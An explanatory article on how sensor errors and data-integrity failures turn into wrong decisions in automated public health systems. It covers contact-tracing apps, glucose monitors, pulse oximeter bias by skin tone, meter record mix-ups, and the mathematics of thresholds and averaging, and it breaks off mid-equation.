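# How sensor errors become wrong decisions in automated public health systems

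## From sensor reading to health decision

Automated public health systems use sensor readings of people or their surroundings to make decisions that affect health, such as sending a quarantine notice, issuing an outbreak alert or changing an insulin dose, with little or no human involvement. Every sensor is wrong some of the time. Whether a wrong reading leads to a wrong decision depends on the system's pipeline, the steps from measurement to action.

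Health agencies automate contact tracing largely because they run out of staff. Vogt, Haire and colleagues report in *Effectiveness evaluation of digital contact tracing for COVID-19 in New South Wales* that 619 COVID-19 cases in the Australian state between May and November 2020 had more than 25,300 close contacts, about 41 each. Tracing by interview also has problems that more staff would not fix. In *Individual level analysis of digital proximity tracing for COVID-19 in Belgium*, Geenen, Raymenants and colleagues (2023) point out that memories fade and that an infected person cannot name a stranger who sat next to them. A phone can, in principle, record that contact and send a warning without anyone making a call. They cite an estimate that the UK's app cut cases by 5–33% in its first three months, with 28% of the population using it regularly. The gain in speed was smaller than many people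 assumed. Among the students they studied in Leuven, Belgium, the Belgian app's warning reached contacts a mean of 1.2 days after the infected person's test result.

### "Garbage in, garbage out"

A computer that receives faulty input will produce faulty output, a problem programmers call "garbage in, garbage out." Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) reproduces the earliest known article to print the phrase, from the Indiana newspaper *The Hammond Times* of 10 November 1957. In it, an Army programmer, William Mellin, explains that a machine cannot correct its programmer's mistakes because it cannot think for itself.

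Nobody knows who coined the phrase "garbage in, garbage out." Mellin did not claim it. George Fuechsel, an IBM instructor, believed that he had come up with it in 1958 or 1959, but ended his account by asking "Did I?" Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, 'Garbage In, Garbage Out'?* traces how the story of Fuechsel's authorship spread. In 2007 an anonymous Wikipedia editor stated as fact that he coined the phrase, a book printed the same story, and in 2011 Wikipedia cited the book as support.

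"Garbage in, garbage out" can also serve as an excuse. In December 1961 W. E. Patton complained to the *Los Angeles Times* that data-processing staff used the phrase to defend themselves, when a proper system should have controls on its input, processing and output. The complaint applies well to health systems, whose designers know in advance that some readings will be wrong. The phrase also doesn't indicate how much an error will affect the result. A reading 10% too high may change nothing, or it may put someone over a limit. The programmers' glossary entry *GIGO* includes a later joke version, "Garbage In, Gospel Out", as a comment on people's excessive trust in computerised data.

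### What counts as a sensor

In public health, a sensor is anything that regularly records some state of the world in a form that a pipeline can use. Body-worn devices are the most familiar kind. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* puts the number of smartwatches with optical pulse sensors at half a billion, roughly one for every sixteen people. Phones act as sensors when they log their location or nearby devices. Environmental monitors include air-quality stations and the samplers that collect sewage for virus tests. Disease surveillance also uses reporting streams, such as laboratory results, emergency-department visits and web searches about symptoms.

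Many of these sensors measure a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the one that matters. The high-blood-pressure alert on the Apple Watch, for example, uses pulse signals instead of blood pressure measurements (Apple, 2025). The watch records 60 seconds of pulse signal through the skin about every two hours and keeps only the readings taken while the wearer is sitting still. A trained model gives each reading a risk score. After 30 days the software averages the scores and compares the average with a threshold.

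Unlike physical sensors, many reporting streams were not built to measure what they are now used to measure. An engineer can measure a thermometer's error by placing it beside a more accurate one, but a stream of web searches has no such reference instrument. Biemer, in *Data Quality and Inference Errors*, describes this as "found" data and lists its problems: people missing from the file, people in it twice, and entries that do not belong there. Missing people are harder to notice than blank fields because they leave no record in the file.

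The meaning of a data stream can also change while its format stays the same. Google Flu Trends estimated flu activity from searches, and Biemer reports that its estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks. One explanation is that Google had begun to recommend flu-related searches to people who typed "fever" or "cough", and the system counted those searches.

### The pipeline, step by step

Most COVID-19 tracing apps ran on a phone service from Google and Apple. Google's *Overview of COVID 19 Exposure Notification* illustrates the service with two strangers, Alice and Bob, who sit a few feet apart and talk for a long time. Their case is simple enough to show each step of a pipeline: measure, transmit, clean, infer, decide, and act.

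During the conversation, each phone broadcasts an anonymous code over Bluetooth and listens for other phones' codes. It stores each code it picks up, with the time and signal strength. Google's *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification v1.2* recommends a broadcast every 200 to 270 milliseconds but only requires a phone to listen about once every five minutes, so a 15-minute conversation may leave about three readings, or none. For *An Empirical Evaluation of Bluetooth-based Decentralized Contact Tracing in Crowds* (2020), four researchers filmed themselves in a crowd and counted 67 close encounters in the footage. Even with no distance limit, their tracing app registered 19 of these, and no later step could recover the other 48.

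A few days later Bob tests positive and enters the result in the health authority's app. If he consents, his phone uploads the keys to the codes it broadcast over the last 14 days, and Alice's phone checks them against the codes it has stored. This transmission can fail even when every sensor works. In Leuven only 49% of infected app users uploaded their keys. Other systems may have failures of data integrity, where a record arrives late, incomplete or attached to the wrong person.

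The service next cleans the readings. Phone models transmit at different power, so it corrects each reading for the models involved. Schiefelbein, Gervin and colleagues (2022) report in *Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE) Data Collection for COVID-19 Exposure Notification* that some corrections were based on measurements with the phone in a single orientation, and others were extrapolated from similar hardware. In early 2022 many Android models still had the lowest confidence rating. A wrong correction shifts every reading from that model in the same direction, and this bias, unlike random noise, does not average out as readings accumulate.

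Inference turns the cleaned readings into a conclusion about a person, in this case a risk score for Alice. The software takes a strong signal to mean a short distance, weights the minutes at each signal level, and adds up the day's exposures. But human bodies absorb Bluetooth signals. Schiefelbein and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory put phones in the pockets and bags of robotic mannequins and set them 0.5 to 60 feet apart. The mannequins had a foam skin that absorbs radio waves roughly as an adult does. With no body in the way, signal loss tracked distance fairly well. Bodies between the phones distorted it more than the choice of pocket or bag did. The team used a single, well-calibrated phone model, so results would probably be worse in a real population with mixed phones. *Coronavirus Contact Tracing* (2020) reports measurements from some everyday settings in which the signal need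 not weaken with distance at all. The software raises a false alarm when a signal stays strong over a long distance and misses a contact when the signal fades too quickly.

Schiefelbein and colleagues partly defend the method. Distance is only a stand-in for infection risk, and that risk has no sharp cutoff at six feet or 15 minutes, so a rough estimate may be adequate. This seems right for borderline encounters but less convincing when the signal passes through a wall. Geenen and colleagues note that the false contacts in the New South Wales app were often people in another room of the same building.

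Alice's phone shows an alert if her score for the day exceeds a threshold. Health authorities choose the threshold and the weights, and in the United States the target was the official definition of a close contact, 15 minutes or more within six feet. Strict rules discard some of the encounters the sensor has detected. In the crowd experiment, 16 of the 67 encounters (24%) passed a two-metre setting, and a 15-minute minimum lowered the detection rate to 7.5%.

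Plain mistakes unrelated to Bluetooth also happen at this step, and they caused the UK's NHS COVID-19 app both to miss alerts and to send unnecessary ones. ITPro's *NHS COVID-19 app failed to ask users to self-isolate* reported that the app ran at the wrong sensitivity from its launch in September 2020 and failed to warn thousands of users whose scores should have triggered an alert. The following summer, *Thousands isolated unnecessarily because of NHS Covid app error* (Sly, 2021) reported that the app was looking back five days before a positive test instead of two.

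Finally, the system alerts Alice to the exposure and recommends a test and quarantine. She may miss the alert, distrust it or ignore it. Early users of the NHS app had reason to distrust alerts because Google and Apple's software sent them "ghost" exposure notifications that did not require them to isolate. The government announced a fix on 29 October 2020 in *NHS COVID-19 app updates across England and Wales*.

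Losses at successive steps multiply. In Leuven, 46% of infected students used the app, 49% of those uploaded their keys, 45% of the contacts used the app, and 43% of those contacts received an alert. Geenen and colleagues calculated that, overall, the app alerted 4.3% of exposed contacts. Only the 43% reflects the sensor and its software, and that figure is based on just 40 people. With a flawless sensor and the other rates unchanged, the total would still have been only about 10%.

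### Advising, deciding and acting alone

The harm from a wrong inference depends partly on whether a person can stop the system from acting on it. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) classify human involvement by its causal role. They call a person a "gate" if the system needs that person's approval before it acts, and a "switch" if the system acts by default but the person can step in.

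Systems that advise have a gate, a human step that must happen before the output takes effect. In New South Wales, for example, Australia's COVIDSafe app suggested contacts, and public health staff judged which of them met the definition of a close contact. On Baum and Laux's account, even a routine signature is a gate if it is required in this way.

In other systems, the software's decisions take effect unless someone objects. A health department could let software issue quarantine orders every evening, except those an officer cancels within the hour. The officer's screen might look much the same as in an advisory system, but if the officer is busy or asleep, every order goes out, whereas in an advisory system none would.

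Some systems act alone because the action comes too fast for anyone to correct. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency brake. A medical counterpart is an insulin pump that adjusts the dose while the wearer sleeps. People can still control such systems by choosing the settings in advance. The UK government did this with its app's risk threshold, which it said could be adjusted to the stage of the pandemic.

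One system can fit more than one of these descriptions, depending on the decision. No official reviews the alert before it appears on Alice's phone, so the system notifies her on its own. But it only advises her to quarantine, since she chooses whether to stay at home. In Israel's 2020 phone-tracking programme, by contrast, people who received a similar message were legally required to isolate.

### Measures of accuracy

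Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags. In Apple's validation study of its blood-pressure alert, the watch flagged 241 of 585 people with hypertension, a sensitivity of 41.2%, and 99 of 1,278 people without it, a false positive rate of 7.7%.

Someone who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. This probability is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are true cases, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is. University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability* (2026) describes an analysis of US adults with no known diagnosis, in which 14% of those under 30 and 45% of those aged 60 and over have hypertension. Applying Apple's two rates to 1,000 people in each group gives the following.

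| Per 1,000 people | Under 30 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| People with hypertension | 140 | 450 |
| Correct alerts (41.2% of them) | 58 | 185 |
| People without hypertension | 860 | 550 |
| False alerts (7.7% of them) | 66 | 42 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 81% |

The bottom row matches the published estimates. With the same error rates, about half of the watch's alerts to young adults are wrong, compared with about a fifth of its alerts to older adults. The absence of an alert is also less reassuring in the older group, where it lowers the chance of hypertension only from 45% to 34%. The real figures may differ somewhat, because the calculation uses one pair of rates for everyone, while Apple found lower sensitivity and fewer false alarms in people under 60.

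All of these measures depend on what counts as a true case. Of the 205 contacts that COVIDSafe suggested, 79 met the definition of a close contact, which gives a positive predictive value of 39%. Few close contacts are infected, so the value would be much lower if only infected contacts counted as true cases. In Leuven, 5.0% of the people who came for a test only because of an app alert had the virus, compared with 9.8% of the contacts found by human tracers who did not use the app.

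The choice of denominator matters just as much. Vogt and colleagues estimated COVIDSafe's sensitivity at 15%, or 35 of the 236 close contacts who could have been expected to have the app. *Population and contact tracer uptake*, a study of New Zealand's tracing app, defines sensitivity over all exposed contacts, whether or not they use the app. By that definition, COVIDSafe's sensitivity was 0.3%, or 79 of about 25,300 close contacts.

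## Kinds of sensor error and loss of data integrity

A health agency can use a false positive rate to measure how often its system goes wrong, but not to find out what to repair. Readings can go wrong in several ways, and fixing one problem may not fix another. For example, a perfect sensor doesn't help if its reading is stored in another patient's record.

### Types of error

Noise is random error that varies from one reading to the next, while bias shifts readings in one direction. Averaging reduces only noise, and a couple of readings may not be enough to tell the two apart. Hoerl and de Mowbray (2026), in *Data Quality Under the Lens*, describe a clinic visit where one of them had a blood-pressure reading of 138/92 from an automated device and 123/82 from a manual measurement five minutes later. The difference may have been noise, or the automated device may read high for everyone. Finding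 out would require comparing the two methods many times.

A cuff that is too small for the arm causes bias because it tends to raise every reading. Hoerl and de Mowbray cite research in which 39% of patients were mistakenly diagnosed with high blood pressure because their cuffs were too small. They also cite a Canadian model in which readings 10 mmHg too high would falsely raise the prevalence of hypertension by 50–63%.

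Drift is bias that changes over time as a sensor ages or loses calibration. Detecting it requires at least two checks against a better instrument, some days apart. A glucose sensor under the skin drifts as the body reacts to it.

A delayed reading is correct for an earlier moment. After a meal, a glucose sensor shows the level from several minutes ago, which is too low while glucose is rising and too high while it is falling. Unlike ordinary bias, this error disappears when the level holds steady.

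An artefact is a false signal caused by the conditions of measurement. Someone who sleeps on a glucose sensor compresses the tissue around it and may get a false low reading, which returns to normal after they roll over. Some drugs, including acetaminophen (paracetamol), can also interfere with the signal.

Dropout is the absence of a reading. Barrick (2025) reproduces a US notice about a bug that could make the Dexcom G6 glucose sensor's phone app close unexpectedly. Dropout is fairly harmless if the user notices it, but a system may mistake a gap for a normal value. An error code can also be ambiguous. According to *FDA flags safety issue with blood glucose meters* (Becker's Hospital Review), the code E-5 on True Metrix meters can mean either a faulty test strip or a glucose level above 600 mg/dL, which is an emergency.

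Finally, proxy error occurs when a sensor correctly measures a quantity that does not reflect the one that matters, as when a strong Bluetooth signal comes from someone behind a wall.

### How a glucose sensor goes wrong

Several of these errors occur together in the continuous glucose monitor, a thin filament that people with diabetes wear under the skin for a week or two. It takes a reading every one to five minutes. In *Limits to the Evaluation of the Accuracy of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Systems* (2018), Schrangl, Reiterer and colleagues explain how it works. The filament produces a small electrical current that rises roughly in a straight line with the glucose in the fluid between the cells. The software reverses this relationship:

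$$\text{glucose estimate} = \frac{\text{current} - \text{background current}}{\text{sensitivity}}$$

Sensitivity here means the extra current a sensor produces for each extra unit of glucose, not the accuracy measure of the same name. It varies between sensors of the same design, depending on the production date, the place on the body and how the wearer inserted the filament. The software therefore needs calibration. With older sensors, the wearer pricks a finger once or twice a day and enters the blood glucose reading, which the software uses to calculate the sensor's sensitivity at that time. Manufacturers now calibrate many sensors in the factory.

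Sensitivity also changes after insertion. The immune system responds to the filament as it would to a wound and starts to wall it off, mostly in the first 24 hours, which weakens the current. The software still divides the current by the sensitivity from the last calibration. If sensitivity has since fallen by 10%, the software shows a true level of 100 mg/dL as 90 (ignoring background current).

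Calibration can introduce errors of its own. In a trial that Schrangl and colleagues analysed, the finger-prick meter read lower than a laboratory analyser. The sensor was calibrated against the meter, so it probably read too low as well.

The usual measure of a glucose sensor's accuracy is the mean absolute relative difference (MARD). Researchers compare the sensor's readings with reference blood readings taken at the same times, express each gap as a percentage of the reference, ignore its sign, and take the average:

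$$\text{MARD} = \frac{100\%}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{|\text{sensor}_k - \text{reference}_k|}{\text{reference}_k}$$

If the reference readings are 60, 120 and 200 mg/dL and the sensor shows 72, 108 and 200, the differences are 20%, 10% and 0%, and the MARD is 10%.

Biagi, Ramkissoon and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling the Error of the Medtronic Paradigm Veo Enlite Glucose Sensor*, split the error of one older sensor into parts. Ten people with type 1 diabetes wore two of the sensors at once during eight-hour hospital sessions with a test meal, while staff measured their blood glucose about every 15 minutes. Over 37 sessions the MARD was 11.68%. The model treats each reading as

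$$\text{reading}(t) = a(t)\,G(t) + b(t) + v(t)$$

where G is the glucose in the fluid around the filament, a is the gain (1 in a perfect sensor), b is a fixed offset (0 in a perfect sensor) and v is noise. Both a and b can drift. G itself follows blood glucose B with a lag τ, according to the equation

$$\tau\,\frac{dG}{dt} = B(t) - G(t)$$

Calibration error alone produced a MARD of 11.3%, noise alone 4.2%, and the lag between blood and fluid alone 3.6%. These figures add up to more than the total because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

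Calibration error was the largest part of the error, and it can be hard to spot. On average, the gain fell by 0.0009 a minute and the offset rose by 0.09 mg/dL a minute. At a true level of 100 mg/dL these changes cancel, so someone who checked the average sensor at that level would find no drift. At 200 mg/dL, however, the same sensor's reading would fall by about 5 mg/dL an hour. Individual sensors varied widely around the average.

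The lag averaged 9.4 minutes but ranged from under a minute to over 20. It matters most when glucose changes quickly. In the model, if glucose falls steadily by 2 mg/dL a minute, a 9.4-minute lag makes the sensor read about 19 mg/dL too high. A wearer whose blood glucose had dropped to 65 mg/dL, which is too low, would see a normal reading of 84. In these sessions, glucose changed by less than 1 mg/dL a minute 77% of the time, which helps explain why the lag added so little to the MARD.

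The noise would also be hard to average out. Most of it appeared in both of a person's sensors at once, with a typical variance of 27.4, compared with 8.7 for the noise specific to each sensor. Averaging the two sensors' readings would halve only the sensor-specific variance, reducing the total by about 12%. Successive errors also resembled each other, so averaging a few consecutive readings would help less than if the errors were independent.

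A single MARD figure hides differences in accuracy across glucose levels. Biagi and colleagues found a MARD of 16.6% for glucose levels below 70 mg/dL and 9.6% for levels above 180. Only about 2% of the measurements were below 70, so the overall MARD is a poor measure of accuracy in the range where a wearer may need to act fastest.

A sensor's MARD also depends on how researchers run the trial. Schrangl and colleagues point out that published studies give markedly different MARDs for the same sensor. The number of comparisons, the accuracy of the reference meter and the mix of glucose levels affect the figure. As sensors improve, these conditions account for more of the MARD, so small differences between the advertised MARDs of current sensors mean little unless they come from the same trial.

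*Beyond Mean Absolute Relative Difference (MARD)* (Acanfora, Pedone and colleagues, 2025), an opinion piece without new measurements, objects that MARD ignores the timing, direction and clinical consequences of errors. Arithmetic supports the point about direction. A sensor that always reads 10% high and one that always reads 10% low both have a MARD of 10%, but the high readings encourage the wearer to take too much insulin and the low readings too little. False low readings were the concern with a batch of FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors. The maker linked that batch to seven deaths, according to the consumer publication *Worst Pills, Best Pills*.

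Acanfora and colleagues want regulators to consider other measures alongside MARD, such as an error grid, which sorts errors by the harm they could do, and how often a sensor detects low glucose. These would give a better idea of a sensor's safety, though an error grid requires someone to judge how harmful each error is.

### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

An average can also hide a bias that differs between groups of people, as in the well-studied case of the pulse oximeter. This device clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. How much of each the blood absorbs depends on how much oxygen it carries, and the device uses the ratio to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen.

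In 2020 Sjoding and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that pulse oximeters missed low blood oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. When the oximeter read 92–96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, uses these figures to warn that a hospital may send home a patient who needs oxygen.

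Comparing racial groups cannot show whether skin colour itself causes pulse oximeter errors. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* reports experiments on live pigs that support a physical explanation. Pigment makes the absorption of red light respond less to changes in oxygen, which weakens the oximeter's response.

The best recent measurements in patients come from *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026). The team tested five fingertip models that England's National Health Service (NHS) had supplied for home use during the COVID-19 pandemic. They compared more than 11,000 oximeter readings with arterial blood samples from 903 patients in 24 intensive care units, and measured skin tone with an optical instrument instead of relying on recorded ethnicity or colour charts.

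At the same true saturation, oximeter readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin. This small difference greatly affected the detection of low oxygen. NHS guidance told home users to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. When true saturation was 92% or lower, the oximeters read above 94% in, depending on the model, 7.6–62.2% of cases for dark skin and 1.2–26.9% for light skin.

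The effect of dark skin on an oximeter's accuracy depends on the person's oxygen saturation. All five models read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones. The upward shift on dark skin therefore made readings less accurate at low saturations but could make them more accurate at high ones, and it led to fewer false alarms. Missed cases matter more than false alarms, though, in a scheme meant to catch people whose oxygen is falling.

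The exact figures may not apply at home, because critically ill patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which can increase the bias. Earlier evidence was mixed. Martin and colleagues cite one study of about 400 patients that found a larger bias on darker skin and another of similar size that found no effect, although both judged skin tone subjectively.

Other diagnoses that rely on oxygen readings may have the same problem. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study of sleep tests by researchers at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group. Scoring based on oxygen readings identified roughly 20% fewer of the breathing events visible in airflow for Black participants than for white participants. One would expect this gap if skin pigment dampens an oximeter's response to a drop in oxygen.

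The industry's standard measure of accuracy hardly registers such a bias. Known as accuracy root mean square, or A_RMS, it combines bias with random error:

$$A_{RMS} = \sqrt{\text{bias}^2 + \text{random error}^2}$$

If the random error is 3 percentage points, a bias of 1.5 points raises A_RMS only from 3.0 to about 3.4. Martin and colleagues found no consistent pattern in A_RMS across skin tones, despite the large differences in missed cases. The international standard for oximeters, which is under revision, relies on A_RMS, requires data from only ten people and has no requirement about skin tone.

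Manufacturers still advertise A_RMS. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports an A_RMS of 1.6% "across diverse skin tones" for a sensor that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in July 2026. A figure this low limits how large the bias can be, but it does not show how much the bias differs between groups.

The FDA proposed stricter tests in January 2025. Its draft guidance recommends at least 150 participants with a range of skin tones, and limits on how much the bias may vary between them. Martin and colleagues think these limits may be too loose. For the saturations they studied, the draft would allow the bias to vary by 1.5 percentage points across a wide range of skin tones, which is about the largest difference they found.

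The draft has not changed US practice so far. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) is labeled "Not for implementation", and its recommendations are non-binding. In mid-2026, FDA's information page, *Pulse Oximeters*, still listed it as a draft that would replace the 2013 guidance once final.

### When the reading is right and the record is wrong

A pipeline can also corrupt a reading after the sensor takes it, by altering it, losing part of it or attaching it to the wrong person, place or time. Comparing the stored value with the original reading can distinguish this loss of data integrity from a sensor error. If the original was accurate but the stored copy is wrong, missing or in the wrong file, the sensor did not cause the error.

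In October 2026 Nova Biomedical, a US manufacturer, announced a correction to its StatStrip meter, which hospital staff use to test patients' blood glucose. According to the company's account in FDA's *Nova Biomedical® Announces Global Medical Device Correction for StatStrip® Glucose Hospital Meter* (2026), the previous patient's details may remain on the screen when a nurse scans a patient's barcode. If the nurse accepts them, the meter files the new result under the previous patient.

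One such mix-up can harm two people. Suppose a nurse tests patient A and then patient B, whose glucose is high. If B's result goes into A's record, A may receive insulin unnecessarily, which can cause dangerously low blood sugar, while B goes untreated. Testing the meter's accuracy would not reveal the fault. In OSUWMC's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026), a memo to staff at Ohio State University's medical centre, the hospital's testing team stressed that the glucose result itself is accurate.

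According to the memo, there were 24 customer reports. Nova Biomedical's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2026), sent to customers in July, described the problem as rare and said the company knew of no serious adverse events. But the 24 reports include only the mix-ups that someone noticed, and staff have little reason to suspect a plausible glucose value in the wrong record.

Nova stopped shipping the meters and told users to check the name on the screen after every scan. The FDA later put the recall in its most serious category. By 30 October, the agency was advising hospitals with an alternative meter to use that instead until a software update was available, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026).

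An earlier fault in the same meter altered the values themselves. FDA's *Glucose and Glucose/Ketone Meter Correction* explains that the meter could send incorrect results to a hospital's records if someone opened the screen of past results while the meter was still transmitting. Nova corrected the software in 2024 but told customers they probably could not identify and fix the wrong results already in their records. Nobody had reported an injury. The 2024 repair did not prevent the patient mix-up, which affects all versions of the software.

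Duplicate records do the most damage when a system counts cases. If a laboratory sends the same positive test twice and the surveillance software does not detect the copy, the software counts one infection as two, even though both records are accurate.

### Fever screening as a hard case

These distinctions are harder to apply when a correct reading leads to a wrong conclusion. Suppose an airport screens passengers for infection with an infrared forehead thermometer. The thermometer correctly measures an infected passenger's skin temperature as 34°C, and staff let the passenger through.

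The reading is an accurate measurement of skin temperature. The mistake is inferring from it that the passenger is not infected, which assumes that skin temperature reflects internal body temperature and that infected people have a fever. Cold air may have cooled the passenger's forehead, or the infection may not have caused a fever. If half of infected passengers have no fever, screening will miss them even if it measures body temperature perfectly.

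One way to test for proxy error is to imagine replacing the sensor with a perfect one. If the system would still reach the wrong conclusion, it has a proxy error, and better thermometers will not fix it.

Whether a sensor is at fault depends on the quantity it is supposed to report. Some infrared thermometers add a correction to the skin reading and display an estimate of body temperature. If such a device displays a normal body temperature for a feverish passenger with a cold forehead, its output is wrong, even though its infrared detector worked correctly.

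A glucose sensor may measure the fluid around its filament perfectly and still lag blood glucose by several minutes. Its users want to know their blood glucose, so they can reasonably count the delay as a device error. Similarly, skin pigment would affect an oximeter's readings even if its light detector were flawless.

Hoerl and de Mowbray list clinical recommendations for measuring blood pressure, including using the right size of cuff and not talking during the measurement. A cuff that is too small misstates the pressure at the time of measurement. If the patient is talking, the cuff may correctly measure a temporary rise, and the error comes from treating that reading as the patient's usual pressure.

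To decide who must fix an error, a health authority needs to specify what each device should report and what the authority will infer from that report. In the airport example, the manufacturer is responsible for the device measuring skin temperature correctly, and the authority is responsible for the assumption that an infected passenger will have a warm forehead.

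## How errors grow, cancel or cross a threshold

A glucose reading that is 12 mg/dL too low may make an insulin dose slightly too small, set off a false alarm or have no effect. Designers can often predict which of these will happen using fairly simple mathematics, if they know whether the error is noise or bias and whether errors tend to occur together.

### Smooth calculations

In a smooth calculation, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output. Suppose that one unit of insulin lowers someone's glucose by about 50 mg/dL, and that a device calculates a correction dose as

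$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{glucose reading} - \text{target}}{50}$$

A reading 12 mg/dL too high adds 12/50 = 0.24 units to the dose. The factor 1/50 is the slope of the calculation, the change in dose for each 1 mg/dL change in the reading. A steeper slope would turn the same reading error into a larger dosing error.

Statisticians describe the size of noise by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, or by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. For a smooth calculation f with input x,

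$$\text{Var}[f(x)] \approx (\text{slope of } f)^2 \times \text{Var}(x)$$

If the noise has a standard deviation of 12 mg/dL, its variance is 144. The variance of the dose is then 144/50², or 0.0576, and its standard deviation is 0.24 units.

When a calculation has several inputs with independent errors, their contributions add up:

$$\text{Var}(f) \approx (\text{slope}_1)^2\,\text{Var}(x_1) + (\text{slope}_2)^2\,\text{Var}(x_2) + \dots$$

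Independent errors partly cancel when two readings are added, because one reading is sometimes too high when the other is too low. If each reading's error has a standard deviation of 12, the error in their sum has a standard deviation of about 17. It would be 24 if the two errors were perfectly correlated.

The slope formula treats the calculation as a straight line over the range of likely errors. The *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, 2023), the international handbook on measurement error, describes how to check whether this approximation is good enough. The user simulates many random input errors, runs each one through the full calculation and compares the spread of the results with the formula's answer. If the two don't match, the simulation is more reliable.

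A straight line is a poor fit for the relationship between Bluetooth signal strength and distance. In open space, a radio signal loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Suppose two people are 2 metres apart, and the way they hold their phones is equally likely to make the signal 6 decibels too strong or too weak. The software would estimate either 1 metre or 4 metres, for an average of 2.5 metres. The signal errors average to zero, but converting the signal to distance produces an upward bias of half a metre.

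### Thresholds

Many health decisions are yes-or-no, and the slope formula does not help with them. If an alarm sounds below 70 mg/dL, an error of −6 has no effect when the true level is 100, because the reading is 94, but it causes a false alarm when the true level is 75, because the reading is 69.

For a threshold, the useful quantity is the probability that a reading falls on the wrong side. Suppose true glucose is 100 mg/dL and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12. The probability of an alarm is

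$$P(\text{alarm}) = \Phi\left(\frac{70 - (100 + \text{bias})}{12}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With no bias, the cut-off is 2.5 standard deviations below the average reading, and a single reading gives a false alarm about 0.6% of the time. A bias of −15 reduces the gap to 1.25 standard deviations and raises the false-alarm rate to about 11%. The average reading has fallen by 15%, but false alarms are 17 times as common.

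Even a 0.6% chance of a false low reading matters when a device takes a reading every five minutes. If someone's glucose stayed at 100 all day, an average of 1.8 of the day's 288 readings would be below 70. Because errors accumulate over repeated decisions, *A Decision Risk Assessment and Alleviation Framework under Data Quality Challenges* (Yuan, Adjallah and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for automated factories, adds up the expected losses from every decision over a period instead of judging decisions one at a time.

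Moving the cut-off can reduce one kind of wrong decision, but it usually increases the other. If the sensor has no bias, a low blood sugar alarm set at 70 misses about 20% of readings taken at a true level of 60. Raising the alarm level to 80 cuts the misses to about 5%, but false alarms at a true level of 100 rise from 0.6% to 4.8%. JCGM recommends choosing limits that balance the two risks. Low blood sugar can cause seizures, so most people would probably accept some extra false alarms.

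A small bias near a cut-off can be expensive. In *The Impact of Calibration Error in Medical Decision Making*, Gallaher, Mobley and colleagues (2004) studied blood calcium tests for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The normal range is typically 8.9 to 10.1 mg/dL, and a high result may lead to hormone tests, X-rays and scans. Using the records of more than 89,000 Mayo Clinic patients from 1998–1999, they calculated how the cost of follow-up rose with the first calcium result. They estimated that if every result were 0.1 mg/dL too high, about 1% of a typical reading, follow-up would cost an extra $8–31 per patient. A bias of 0.5 mg/dL would add $34–89.

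Interviews with laboratory managers and manufacturers suggested that up to 15% of calcium tests could have a bias in this range, which would cost the United States $60–199 million a year. These figures are rough because the team applied one hospital's habits to the whole country and did not observe any miscalibrated laboratories.

Even a 1% bias can about double the share of healthy people whose readings exceed a limit. If their readings follow a bell curve centred on 9.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 2.3% will exceed a limit of 10.1. An upward bias of 0.1, which is about 1%, raises this to 4.8%, and a bias of 0.5 raises it to 37%. The costs that Gallaher and colleagues estimated rise less steeply, probably because doctors consider how far a result is over the limit, which software with a strict cut-off would not do.

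Doctors usually respond to a high calcium result by first repeating the test. This helps if the cause was noise, but if the laboratory uses the same miscalibrated analyser, the second result will have the same bias and seem to confirm the first.

### Averaging and correlated errors

Averaging is the standard remedy for noise. JCGM (2008) gives the rule for n independent readings:

$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\text{Var}(\text{single reading})}{n}$$

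Averaging 12 readings therefore reduces a standard deviation of 12 mg/dL to 12/√12, or about 3.5 mg/dL. If the sensor has no bias, averaging almost eliminates false alarms when the true level is 100 mg/dL.

Averaging makes false alarms more common when bias pushes the average reading past the cut-off. A bias of −35, for example, puts the average reading at 65, below the cut-off of 70. A single reading then gives a false alarm about 66% of the time, because noise pushes the other 34% of readings back above 70. Averaging 12 independent readings removes most of this noise and raises the false-alarm rate to about 93%. In general, averaging brings the result closer to the sensor's long-run average, whether or not that average is correct.

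A steady reading is weak evidence that a sensor is accurate. The review *Continuous glucose monitoring in neonates* warns that sensor drift can make a newborn's glucose appear constant while it is falling. The readings alone would not reveal the problem, and staff might trust the sensor more because its line on the screen looks smoother.

Averaging also reduces error less when successive errors are correlated, as they are in glucose sensors, than when readings are independent. JCGM warns that the rule for independent readings may then be unsuitable.

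The size of the effect is known for one widely used sensor, the Dexcom G6. Vettoretti, Battocchio and colleagues (2019), in *Development of an Error Model for a Factory-Calibrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensor*, compared 79 of these sensors with laboratory blood measurements during three 12-hour clinic sessions spread over ten days. After separating out the calibration error and the lag between blood and tissue, they described the remaining noise v by its two previous values:

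$$v_t = 1.30\,v_{t-1} - 0.42\,v_{t-2} + w_t$$

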